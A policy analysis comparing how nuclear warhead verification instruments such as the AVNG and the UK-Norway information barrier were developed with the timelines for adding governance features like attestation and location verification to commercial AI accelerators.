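# Nuclear verification devices and governance features in commercial AI chips: how their development differs

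## Two kinds of verification hardware and the stages of their development

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to its terms. States verify nuclear arms control agreements through declarations, satellites and on-site inspections, and laboratories have designed special instruments for objects that inspectors may not look at directly. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) might need similar checks. Such agreements are still largely proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that many of them borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, and rely on verification inside the chips that train AI models. Some nuclear instruments took many years to develop. Whether those years are a fair guide to AI hardware depends on how the two kinds of hardware differ and on which years of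 development one counts.

### A container reader and a data-centre chip

In 2007 Norway and the United Kingdom set out to build an instrument for a future inspection in which one state checks that another is dismantling nuclear warheads. The inspectors are not allowed to see the warhead, because its design is secret and unrestricted access would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their instrument, described in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), therefore examines a sealed container from outside. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays that reach it, and a program in an electronic unit compares them with those of the declared material. The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it. It then deletes everything it has recorded.

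Engineers designed this bespoke device for one verification task and built two copies. It is also an information barrier, meaning equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The host is the state or company that owns the warhead, facility or data centre under inspection, and the inspecting party is the state or body that checks the host's compliance. An information barrier protects the host's secrets, but *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that it also withholds the data that could confirm the host's declaration. The inspecting party sees only a coloured light, so it has to trust the device. For this reason, Norway and the United Kingdom used standard commercial components and made the unit modular, so that the inspecting party can ask the host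 to swap any module and then examine the one removed.

An accelerator is a chip designed for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that fill data centres. A governance feature is a function in or on such a chip that proves, records or limits where the chip is or how it is used. Many proposed features build on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. Ansari describes how this works on Nvidia's H100, an accelerator with 80 billion transistors. The manufacturer fuses secret keys onto the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries a valid signature. It can then issue a report for another processor to verify. In the setup Intel documents for its own verification service, the GPU's evidence is sent to a service run by Nvidia, and the customer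 receives a signed token with the results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

Attestation can also help locate a chip. A server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, provided the secret key has not left the chip.

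Confidential computing, the closest counterpart to the information barrier, is a set of chip functions that hide data and code from the machine's operator and can attest to what is running. Cloud customers use them to protect their data from the data centre's owner. An AI developer might one day use them to show a regulator that a safety test ran, or that a training run stayed below a limit, without handing over the model. According to Ansari, this use on accelerators still needs research and development.

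The two kinds of hardware can do a similar job, but they differ more in how they are developed. The makers of the container reader wanted it to be simple enough for a suspicious foreigner to take apart, but nobody can do that with an accelerator. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), complete physical inspection of modern digital circuits is not possible at present, and the information barrier in that work uses analog electronics instead. An accelerator also involves a third party, a private vendor, whose customers buy it for computing power and mostly have no interest in verification.

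Some hardware falls between the two kinds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss both features inside the chip and add-on devices, such as network taps and power sensors, that a host could attach to accelerators it already owns. They warn that many of the technologies in both groups have yet to be built or stress-tested.

### Six stages

Saying that a device "took eight years" to develop means little without knowing when the count started and stopped. Dividing development into six stages makes it possible to compare devices.

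| Stage | Bespoke nuclear device | Governance feature in an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated requirement | Governments write down what the device must show and what it must hide | A legislature, treaty body or large buyer fixes what the chip must prove |
| 2. Working prototype | One instrument gives correct answers on a test object | The function works on real chips in a trial |
| 3. Acceptance by both sides | Host and inspecting party agree to rely on the same device | Host and inspecting party agree to rely on a vendor's chip |
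| 4. First operational use | The device gives a result in a real inspection | Somebody uses the chip's report to judge compliance with a real rule |
| 5. Sufficient coverage | Instruments stand at every place that needs one | Enough of the accelerators in use carry a working feature |
| 6. Repair after a flaw | Both sides trust the corrected device again | A fix reaches the chips already sold, or new chips replace them |

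Stage 1 can delay a project. A device that tests a warhead for agreed properties needs a list of those properties. Because the list has to describe real warheads, it may itself be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors. It was still a bill in early December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so engineers could not yet treat its terms as fixed.

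Acceptance requires both certification and authentication. Certification assures the host that a device is safe and reveals nothing beyond the agreed result. Authentication assures the inspecting party that the device works as agreed and that nobody has altered it. These requirements can conflict. Certification may give the host private access to the equipment, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls a prime opportunity for tampering. MacArthur and colleagues add that either side can veto the design. A technically excellent prototype may therefore never get past stage 2.

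The Norwegian-British reader is a prototype that is easy to mistake for a more developed device. Both copies worked in a field exercise in June 2009, but the exercise belongs to stage 2. The "weapon" was a mock-up containing a cobalt-60 source, the treaty was between two invented countries, and the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment that the host supplied.

The two kinds of hardware differ most at stage 5. If every warhead passes through a single dismantlement site, a few instruments are enough. For accelerators, the important measure is coverage, the share of the installed fleet (all accelerators in use) that carries a working feature. Suppose a host owns a million accelerators and 95 per cent of them have the feature. The remaining 50,000 are still enough for a violation, since Baker and colleagues count even the use of thousands of chips over several months as large-scale. CBS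 News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports Nvidia's claim of more than 100,000 GPUs for its location-checking tool, but calculating coverage also requires the size of the fleet.

Stage 6 depends on where the flaw is. A firmware update may fix a mistake in firmware, but Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

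Projects can go through the stages in a different order. Nvidia put confidential computing into the H100 for commercial security, so a product was on sale before any treaty body had asked for it. This can save years at the beginning but saves less time at stage 3, because cloud customers and rival states worry about different attackers. Ansari still finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a state with physical possession of the chip.

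For the same reason, readiness ratings need careful interpretation. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: "speculative", "requires R&D", "near-term" and "currently deployable". The top rating includes functional prototypes as well as production systems, so a mechanism can receive it at stage 2, before achieving acceptance or coverage.

### Engineering time and calendar time

Engineering time is the time people spend designing, building, testing and correcting the hardware. Calendar time is all the time between two dates, including months spent waiting for a treaty, a budget or permission to enter a site.

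In a hypothetical project, two governments sign a requirement for a container reader, and a laboratory has a working prototype after two years. Acceptance takes three more years, one for tests and redesign and two spent waiting for money and for access to a weapons facility. A parliament then takes two years to approve the treaty, while the finished device stays in storage. The first real inspection comes at the end of year seven. Equipping the other sites takes another year. The devices run for a year before somebody finds a flaw, and the two sides need one more year to fix it and to trust the result.

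The laboratory can accurately call this a two-year project, but it took seven years to reach the first inspection and ten to reach the repair. Of those ten years, five were spent on engineering, four on waiting and one in ordinary operation. Using ten years as a benchmark for AI hardware assumes that it will also spend four years waiting, while using two years leaves out the time needed for acceptance, installation and repair.

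The measured length of real projects also depends on which stages are counted. The British government voiced interest in such cooperation in 2005, joint development began in 2007 and the field exercise followed in 2009, so the project took four years counted from the first interest or two counted from the start of development. Yet the United Kingdom-Norway Initiative (2015) reported that work on the same information barrier had continued throughout 2010 to 2015. These dates alone don't show how much of the time engineers spent at the bench. Sometimes technical work continues after the political project ends, as it did when scientists carried on with the prototype from the Trilateral Initiative, a US, Russian and IAEA project. On the AI side, an estimate for on-chip metering that Ansari relays gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, so quoting only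 the first part makes the timeline look much shorter.

Work and waiting can't be completely separated. A small budget slows the engineering itself, since a smaller team takes longer. Accelerators also face a delay that the container reader never did, because a new circuit has to wait for the next chip design that has room for it. A political crisis could shorten a ratification debate without shortening that wait much.

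### Baker's case for the nuclear comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains in detail why nuclear verification might be a useful precedent. It considers the narrow case of rules on training AI models with very large numbers of specialised chips, where mechanisms in the chips help to show compliance. One such mechanism would be a log of chip activity that reveals any tampering.

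Baker finds several problems common to nuclear and AI chip verification. Nuclear material can fuel a power station or a bomb, and accelerators can do permitted or forbidden work, so possession alone doesn't show a violation and inspectors must account for the whole inventory. Facilities hold secrets even when the host complies. The rules bind companies as well as governments. A state might also value a violation enough to put great resources into hiding it.

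He then identifies which of the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations would probably come up again with AI. He counts a difficulty as manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system despite a difficulty at least as great, and that system had a good record. On secrecy, he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that under New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their shape. On cost, he roughly calculates that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation. He thinks the lack of precedent is less worrying than it seems, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections, for instance, at first covered only research and experimental reactors.

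This optimism rests on a good but limited record. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of three types of treaty, but says that some of these systems have hardly faced a serious attempt to cheat. A weaker predecessor failed badly in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors visited.

Baker also acknowledges differences between nuclear and AI verification. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect, but a forbidden training run leaves no obvious equivalent. Nuclear verification has never required establishing what software did on a chip. AI verification has the advantage that the production of advanced chips is far more concentrated than the supply of uranium.

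His conclusion comes with two conditions. States need an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, that they can extend when the political will arises. Before that, somebody has to develop privacy-preserving, secure and affordable ways to check hardware. Baker calls these "tall orders", and the hardware condition matters most because his answers on secrecy and cost both assume it has been met. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still expected hosts to be able to get around the chip-based and add-on checks until research had made substantial progress.

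All of this concerns whether verification is feasible. The good nuclear record is weak evidence of how long the hardware would take to develop. Baker says that inspections under the US-Russian treaties involved mostly simple measurement. *Differential fuzz testing* treats direct measurement of warheads, which information barriers are meant to allow, as something for a future treaty. The verification systems that succeeded therefore did so largely without instruments of this kind, whose development most resembles the task ahead for AI. When Baker does compare speeds, the difference comes from legal procedure. The IAEA could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, while a wider scope for inspections needed ratification by national legislatures and took years longer.

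## How nuclear monitoring devices were developed

Laboratories in the United States and Russia had been building devices similar to the Norwegian-British container reader since the late 1990s. Fuller reviews this work in *Verification on the Road to Zero* and finds that very few of the devices got beyond the prototype stage. Most therefore have a date for the prototype, and sometimes for the host's certification, but were never used in an inspection.

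### Why inspectors could not see the measurements

By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia both held more weapons plutonium than their shrinking arsenals needed. They could already offer some of it for IAEA inspection, as the United States did in 1993 with two tonnes, but Shea notes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that a state could withdraw such material at will. In September 1996 the two governments and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to work out a permanent arrangement, in which each state would decide which material to submit but could not take it back.

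Much of this plutonium was still in the form of warhead parts. The states could have processed it first so that it no longer held any secrets, but Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) warned that this might delay inspections by decades. The parties decided to let the IAEA check the classified parts as they were. They also considered asking it to confirm that an object came from a warhead but, according to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, rejected this as too great a security risk. The device therefore only had to show that a closed container held a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium, whether or not it came from a warhead.

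In ordinary inspections, the IAEA measures all the nuclear properties of a material and takes samples. A working group of experts reviewed every measurement method it could identify, starting with those already in use, and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and the parties took this to cover anything they showed the IAEA. The group also looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets at all, but found nothing suitable.

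The experts therefore agreed to take the sensitive measurements behind an information barrier and to compare the results with public reference values. The inspector would see only the answers to three questions about these agreed properties, or "attributes":

- Is plutonium present?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 equal to 0.1 or less?
- Is the mass of plutonium above a minimum agreed for that facility?

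Another option was for the device to compare each new object with a template, the stored signature of a known warhead type. But someone must first establish that the warhead used to make the template is genuine.

### From radiation to a green light

The first two questions can be answered by measuring gamma rays with a germanium detector. Each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so these energies show whether plutonium is present, and the relative strength of the gamma rays at each energy gives the ratio of the isotopes. The limit is 0.1 because, as Shea explains, weapons plutonium in both countries contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

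The mass is harder to measure, because plutonium absorbs most of its own gamma rays and the detector mainly sees the surface. Neutrons escape more easily. Atoms of plutonium-240 sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter surrounds the container with gas-filled tubes and records how often neutrons arrive in groups, from which software can estimate the mass of plutonium-240. The gamma-ray ratio then supplies the rest. If *m* is the mass of plutonium-240 and *r* is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the total mass is roughly

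*M* = *m* (1 + 1/*r*),

ignoring the rarer isotopes. Suppose the counter finds 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.07. The total is then about 2.3 kilograms. With an agreed minimum of 2 kilograms, all three lights turn green, and the inspector learns none of these measured values.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a design that American, Russian and IAEA experts had provisionally agreed on. It became known as the AVNG, for attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays. The device stores its programs in memory that cannot be rewritten, and it has no hard drives. It holds secret data only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and a "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement. The device also has an open mode for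 non-secret test objects, in which inspectors can see the full data and check that the indicator lights show the correct result.

This secrecy slowed the engineering. The Americans had built two prototypes by then, and both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the builders had no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that finding the causes took a great deal of time. Good test objects were also scarce. Inspectors could check the device only against plutonium that was not secret, which might be very different from the warhead parts they wanted to measure.

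### How the Initiative ended

The technical team started work in December 1997 and saw its first prototype in June 1999, at a workshop at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) says the builders deliberately used two different kinds of analyser to prompt debate among the three parties. One was a desktop computer running Windows and standard IAEA software, and the other was a very small computer with minimal software. Nobody certified or authenticated the prototype. The experts wrote the detailed requirements after the demonstration, so part of stage 1 followed stage 2.

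Shea writes that by November 2001 the two states had almost agreed on the text of a model verification agreement. The project was over by September 2002, when a joint statement, quoted by the Acronym Institute, declared that the working group had fulfilled its task. In its final report, the group said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections.

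That finding came from the group that had done the work, and it covered only the method, since nobody had yet built an instrument for actual use. In October 2001 the laboratories were still negotiating contracts for one, and the parties had not fixed the minimum mass. That year Shea called authentication the most challenging task for the IAEA. The parties had only outlined a solution: the host would make several copies, and the IAEA would take one away to examine. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the parties had not settled the cost or the conditions under which material could leave monitoring.

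The instrument was not the reason the effort ended. Cliff and colleagues report that the United States wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA sought Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. A separate US-Russian deal in 2000 on disposing of plutonium drew attention away. Then both countries changed presidents, and the new administrations decided, in Shea's later summary, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away."

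### The Russian-built instrument

Work on the AVNG continued after the Initiative ended. The United States paid for it under a separate agreement on warhead safety and security, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute in Sarov, built the device with help from two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in *AVNG* that the Russian engineers relied more on software to protect secrets than the Americans had, and enclosed the detectors in a shielded room instead of a set of shielded boxes.

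*Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, July 2005) reported that the institute had made the main units and debugged most of the software, but could not finish the installation until Los Alamos exported the measuring equipment. The complete system was ready four years later.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day trial of the AVNG in June 2009. The American observers sat away from the device, in a conference room in an open part of the site, connected by telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To make sure the video was recent, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in it. The operators measured plutonium of different masses and compositions, as well as an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no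 plutonium. They also opened a door during a secret measurement, pressed the emergency button and switched off the power. The device showed the correct lights every time and shut itself down when it was supposed to.

The trial had limits. The institute had made four plutonium sources for testing. One weighed 2 kilograms and had an isotope ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but the account of the three days includes no measurement of it. The device also did not measure a real warhead part. To test the secret mode, the operators filled in the groove that marked an ordinary test container as unclassified.

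According to White, the AVNG was certified for use at the Russian facility. It was originally meant for Mayak, a Russian storage site for plutonium from weapons, where the IAEA would have used it. Instead, the demonstration completed the contract between the laboratories. Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have to authenticate the device before anyone could use it in an agreement. Neither he nor Smith and MacArthur report that it ever entered service.

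One of the American participants thought the AVNG project had taken "much too long". *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) gives staff turnover as one reason, since the project ran for so many years that people leaving caused delays. A footnote adds that the technical experts depended on budgets and policy makers. In the early stages the two teams met twice a year and spoke by telephone every month in between, but the participant still thought they should have talked more. It helped that the three attributes had already been agreed, and Luke doubts whether the design could have gone ahead smoothly otherwise.

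### The United Kingdom and Norway

The British work began in July 1998, when the government's defence review announced an 18-month study of the skills and technology needed to verify nuclear reductions. The test ban already had a monitoring system, and the IAEA inspected civil material, but no international arrangement covered the dismantling of warheads. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, published the study in April 2000, and a research programme followed. Cliff and colleagues list its original subjects as identifying warheads, dismantling them, disposing of the material and monitoring weapons sites. The researchers soon dropped disposal because existing IAEA inspections covered it well enough.

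Britain presented the results to the other members of the NPT and invited them to cooperate, and Norway accepted. This was the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had done such work together. Unlike the American and Russian laboratories, Norway did not know how warheads are made, and Britain could not tell it, which complicated the work. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Persbo and Bjørningstad describe repeated meetings at which experts from both countries and the independent research group VERTIC discussed what inspectors would need.

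The joint development of the container reader took two years, or eleven if counted from the defence review. The first nine of those years went largely to general research and the search for a partner, with little or no work on this device, though the earlier studies probably made its design easier. As in the Trilateral Initiative, no treaty depended on the result.

### Projects with a date to meet

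The best evidence that such instruments can be built quickly is a second American prototype, the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. It was meant to convince a visiting Russian delegation that a device could examine a classified weapon component without revealing any secrets. The requirements date from October 1999, and the demonstration took place at Los Alamos ten months later, on 14–17 August 2000. White reports that the machine checked six attributes in about an hour. These were the Initiative's three plus the age of the plutonium, its symmetry and the absence of plutonium oxide. The system was certified for use at the American site and measured an actual component of a US nuclear weapon, whereas the AVNG never measured a Russian one.

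The two devices used the same physics and came from overlapping groups of experts, but the American one took ten months and the AVNG about eight years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the American team had just finished the 1999 prototype, worked in its own laboratories and did not have to ship equipment to another country. It also documented the system as though Russia would authenticate it, but Russia never had to. Even so, the contrast suggests that a large part of the AVNG's eight years came from how two governments organised the work, and much less from the difficulty of measuring plutonium.

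Political leaders had set a similar pace at the end of the Cold War. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In December 1987 they agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, and in August and September 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site. The second explosion came about nine months after the agreement. Fuller counts the experiment as the first demonstration of a technical information barrier to protect warhead design details.

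The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Earlier agreements to limit missiles had relied on satellites and other national intelligence. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the INF Treaty added on-site inspections. These included portal monitoring, a continuous watch on what leaves a missile plant. The treaty allowed the Soviet SS-25 missile, which carried one warhead, but banned the SS-20, which carried three. Neutron readings could help tell them apart. Fuller describes such measurements on SS-25s as the first use of radiation detection equipment.

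In both cases, governments had already decided to inspect something, so the instruments had a user from the start. Their task was also simpler. For example, a neutron detector that helps tell one warhead from three doesn't need to determine the composition of the plutonium. The short development times also don't include the decades scientists had already spent measuring explosions and counting neutrons.

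The IAEA's routine instruments have a similar advantage. Its inspection agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states have provided for seals and cameras since the early 1970s, so new cameras enter a system that already has trained inspectors, regular funding and the right to install equipment. Langner and colleagues describe standard IAEA radiation instruments as robust, with well-understood methods of authentication. The AVNG used the same kinds of detector and an adapted version of the IAEA's neutron software, but its builders had to invent the barrier around them and a way for both sides to trust that barrier.

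### Building for a single state customer

Because the laboratories had to build only one AVNG, their engineers could design its neutron counter around a single type of container, 49 centimetres wide. They arranged 164 helium tubes in three rings and put the whole system into a shielded room 3.7 metres long. A manufacturer making thousands would have had to consider size, assembly time and containers of other shapes. The laboratories also had no production line to change, so they could try a design and then abandon it, as they did with much of the 1999 prototype.

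Unit cost also mattered less. Mayhew relays an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for verification under the Initiative, including equipment and inspectors. Shea put the cost of disposing of the plutonium at $6.6 billion in the United States and about $2 billion in Russia, and expected the processing to take about 20 years. At $10 million a year, verification would have cost about $200 million over that period, a little over 2 per cent of the $8.6 billion for disposal, so a cheaper germanium detector would hardly have changed the budget.

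Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories built another prototype, the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, using commercial hardware and software wherever possible because neither side was likely to have tampered with products made for the general market. White concludes that this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, since commercial products have many functions that an inspection doesn't need and rarely come with an open design. The team calculated an 82.5 per cent chance that the machine would run for ten years without a replacement part. With only a handful of machines in use, a technician could deal with the remaining failures one by one.

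These projects were also fragile because they were small. Few people had the necessary knowledge and clearances, so losing even one or two could set the work back. The same three people, Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos and Sergey Razinkov and Alexander Livke of VNIIEF, appear on papers about the device from 2001, 2005 and 2010. Political support changed faster than the technical staff. In the Initiative's first five years, the United States had four energy secretaries and Russia had three atomic energy ministers, and Shea notes that the pace of work varied with changes of administration.

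When a government lost interest in an instrument, nobody else wanted to buy it, although some of its parts had other markets. ORTEC, a maker of radiation detectors, sold analysis software that Los Alamos had originally developed, and laboratories around the world used it. But there was no second customer for a room built to measure warhead plutonium and display the results as three coloured lights. According to Fuller, governments are also reluctant to base a treaty on unproven devices. According to Mayhew, the technical work in turn doesn't happen because there is no political will for a treaty.

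### Years per stage

The table counts each device's development time from the first requirement or technical work specific to it. "E" marks mainly engineering time, "W" mainly waiting or political preparation, and "E/W" a mixture of the two that cannot be separated using the published dates. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Device, builder and number built | Time to working prototype | Acceptance by host and inspecting party | First operational use |
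|---|---|---|---|
| First Trilateral prototype, US laboratories, 1 | December 1997 to June 1999: 1.5 years (E) | Neither certified nor authenticated | Never |
| Transparency demonstration, US laboratories, 1 | October 1999 to August 2000: 10 months (E) | US certification, no Russian authentication | Never |
| AVNG, VNIIEF, 1 | July 2001 to June 2009: 8 years (E/W) | Russian certification, no IAEA authentication | Never |
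| Next Generation system, US laboratories, 1 | 2005 to 2008: about 3 years (E) | — | Never |
| UK–Norway reader, joint team, 2 | 1998 to 2007: 9 years of studies and finding a partner (W); 2007 to 2009: 2 years (E) | No authentication in the 2009 exercise | Never |
| Joint Verification Experiment equipment, US and Soviet teams, — | December 1987 to September 1988: 9 months from political agreement (E/W) | Both sides accepted it for the experiment | 1988, in an agreed experiment |
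| INF neutron detectors, — | — | Both sides accepted them | Used in treaty inspections |

The eight-year figure for the AVNG counts from July 2001, when its requirements were published. Counting from the first technical work in December 1997 gives eleven and a half years. Both figures understate the time needed to bring an information barrier into service, because the AVNG had still not passed its final acceptance test. The dates for every other device in the table that never reached an inspection also give only a minimum for the whole process. The two devices that did reach the field had simpler tasks, so they are a weak guide to how long the missing stages would have taken for the others.

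## How a feature gets into a commercial AI chip

The laboratories that built nuclear instruments could change a design for as long as they had funding, whereas engineers of a commercial AI chip work towards a date after which the design can't change. A governance feature that misses this date has to wait for a later chip or use circuits already in the current one. The length of the wait depends on how far the vendor is through its schedule when someone requests the feature, and on whether the feature needs a new circuit.

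### From architecture to volume shipment

Engineers begin designing an accelerator by choosing its architecture, which includes how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory it needs, how it will connect to other chips and how much power it may draw. Every function competes for the same area and power, so a governance feature is cheapest to add at this stage. If the chip must count its own operations, for example, the architects have to reserve space for a counter, for storage that keeps the count when the power is off, and for a secret key used to sign the count.

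In logic design, engineers use a hardware description language to write code that specifies what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Software later turns this code into a layout of transistors and wires.

Alongside this work, engineers do pre-silicon testing by simulating the chip or loading the design into special machines that imitate it fast enough to run real firmware. They cannot test every possible state. A circuit with only 100 one-bit memory cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states (about 10³⁰), and a modern accelerator has billions of transistors. Security functions are especially hard to test. A counter may work correctly in every normal run and still be useless if an attacker can reset it through a maintenance port.

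The design freeze comes next. After that date, adding a new function would delay this generation of the chip. Engineers keep correcting errors after the freeze. They usually scatter spare logic gates across the chip, which they can connect late by changing only the wiring. These gates are enough for a small repair but not for a new security block.

Tape-out means sending the finished design to the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, building up each chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, said this takes 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks. On those figures, engineers wait five or six months after tape-out for the first chips they can switch on.

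First silicon often has faults. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, the Wilson Research Group found that only 14 per cent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75 per cent finished late. Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation in March 2024, then told investors that August that it had changed one of the masks, the stencils a factory uses to print a layer, because too few chips were usable. Volume production began in the quarter that ended in January 2025. The repair was fairly mild because Blackwell's logic worked.

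During qualification, the vendor runs chips for long periods, at high temperatures and at voltages outside the normal range, while server makers test them in complete machines. The chips then ship in volume. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, gives a rough idea of how long these late stages take. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had taped out Rubin's six chips, and in January 2026 Nvidia promised systems for the second half of that year. Even on that schedule, delivery would come at least ten months after tape-out.

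Fewer public figures exist for the whole cycle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* relays the argument that a major change of architecture typically takes two to three years. The people who make this argument oppose a short legal deadline, so they have a reason to choose a high number, but their estimate is within the range of 18 months to four years that Ansari relays for on-chip metering. Google provides a lower bound, having designed, tested, built and installed its first Tensor Processing Unit, an AI accelerator, in 15 months. That chip only ran models that Google had already trained, it was much simpler than an H100, and its first silicon needed no corrections.

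### A new generation every year

Nvidia has described its schedule since 2024 as a "one-year rhythm". Each chip takes several years to develop, but Nvidia can release something new every year because its projects overlap. While one team tests and debugs the first manufactured samples of a chip, another tests the logic of the next chip and a third settles the architecture of the one after that. A vendor that needs three years to develop a chip and releases one every year always has about three in progress.

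Frequent chip releases don't mean that a chipmaker can add a requested feature quickly. In March 2025, Nvidia told customers which chip generations it planned through 2028: Blackwell Ultra for 2025, Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Anyone who asked for a new circuit that month was probably too late for Rubin, which taped out within five months.

Not every annual release on the list is a new architecture. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin Ultra are enlarged or improved versions of the previous year's chips. A vendor may be reluctant to redesign the security circuits for such a version, so the interval between deep changes could be closer to two years than one.

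### One month before the freeze and one month after

Suppose a vendor freezes a design every year on 1 June and ships the chip in volume 15 months later. A requirement arrives on 1 May 2027, one month before the freeze. If the feature is small and engineers have already designed and tested it for another product, they can add it in time. It then ships on 1 September 2028, 16 months after the requirement arrived.

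If the same requirement arrives on 1 July 2027, one month after the freeze, the feature has to wait 11 months for the next freeze, on 1 June 2028. It ships on 1 September 2029, 26 months after the requirement arrived. A two-month delay in a ministry or a parliament has therefore delayed the feature's arrival in data centres by a year.

If the feature still needs six months of design and testing, the request of 1 May also misses the freeze, because the circuit isn't ready until November 2027. The feature then ships in September 2029 whichever request is made, 28 months after the earlier one and 26 months after the later one. If the vendor accepts new security circuits only in a full generation, every two years, and the next opportunity is the June 2029 freeze, the feature ships in September 2030, more than three years after either request.

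The total time is therefore the time needed to develop the feature, plus the wait for the next suitable freeze, plus the time from freeze to shipment. The wait is the easiest part for governments to influence. If they publish a technical specification while they are still negotiating the law or treaty, engineers can start designing the circuit early. A vendor could also include the circuit in its chips and leave it switched off, although the vendor would be paying for silicon before anyone had agreed to use it.

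### Software, settings or new silicon

Only a feature that needs new circuits has to wait for a new chip design. A vendor can add other features by writing software for chips it has already sold, or by changing the firmware or factory settings of an existing design.

| Route | Fastest well-dated example | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on chips already sold | Fleet Intelligence: five months from first report to general release | Chips already in use, if they have the necessary keys | The operator can decline to install it or switch it off |
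| Changed firmware or settings | A800: about ten weeks from licence letter to a product on sale | New units of an existing design, and sometimes older ones through an update | It can only limit or reuse circuits that are already there |
| New silicon | Confidential computing on the H100: 25 months from announcement to general release, after an undisclosed design period | New chips only | It takes longest, and a flaw in the circuit may be permanent |

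The times are measured from different starting points, so they are a better guide to which routes are faster than to how much faster they are. The software route is quick partly because it uses hardware that others had already spent years developing.

### Fleet Intelligence

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported that an American congressman was preparing a bill, later called the Chip Security Act, to verify where AI chips are after they are sold. Satellite navigation is the obvious method, but it works badly because, according to Transformer, the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Timing a signed reply from the chip avoids both problems.

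The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that vendors could introduce such checks in as little as six months and that the firmware update would cost less than a million dollars. The checks would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A trial on H100 chips worked with servers rented from Google's cloud, so this much spending on servers may not be necessary.

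Nvidia had meanwhile built something similar. According to a Reuters report carried by The Star in December, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the company had shown the software privately for some months. The optional software would use the chips' confidential computing functions and the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as accurately as other internet services can. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell because that generation has more security features for attestation than its predecessors.

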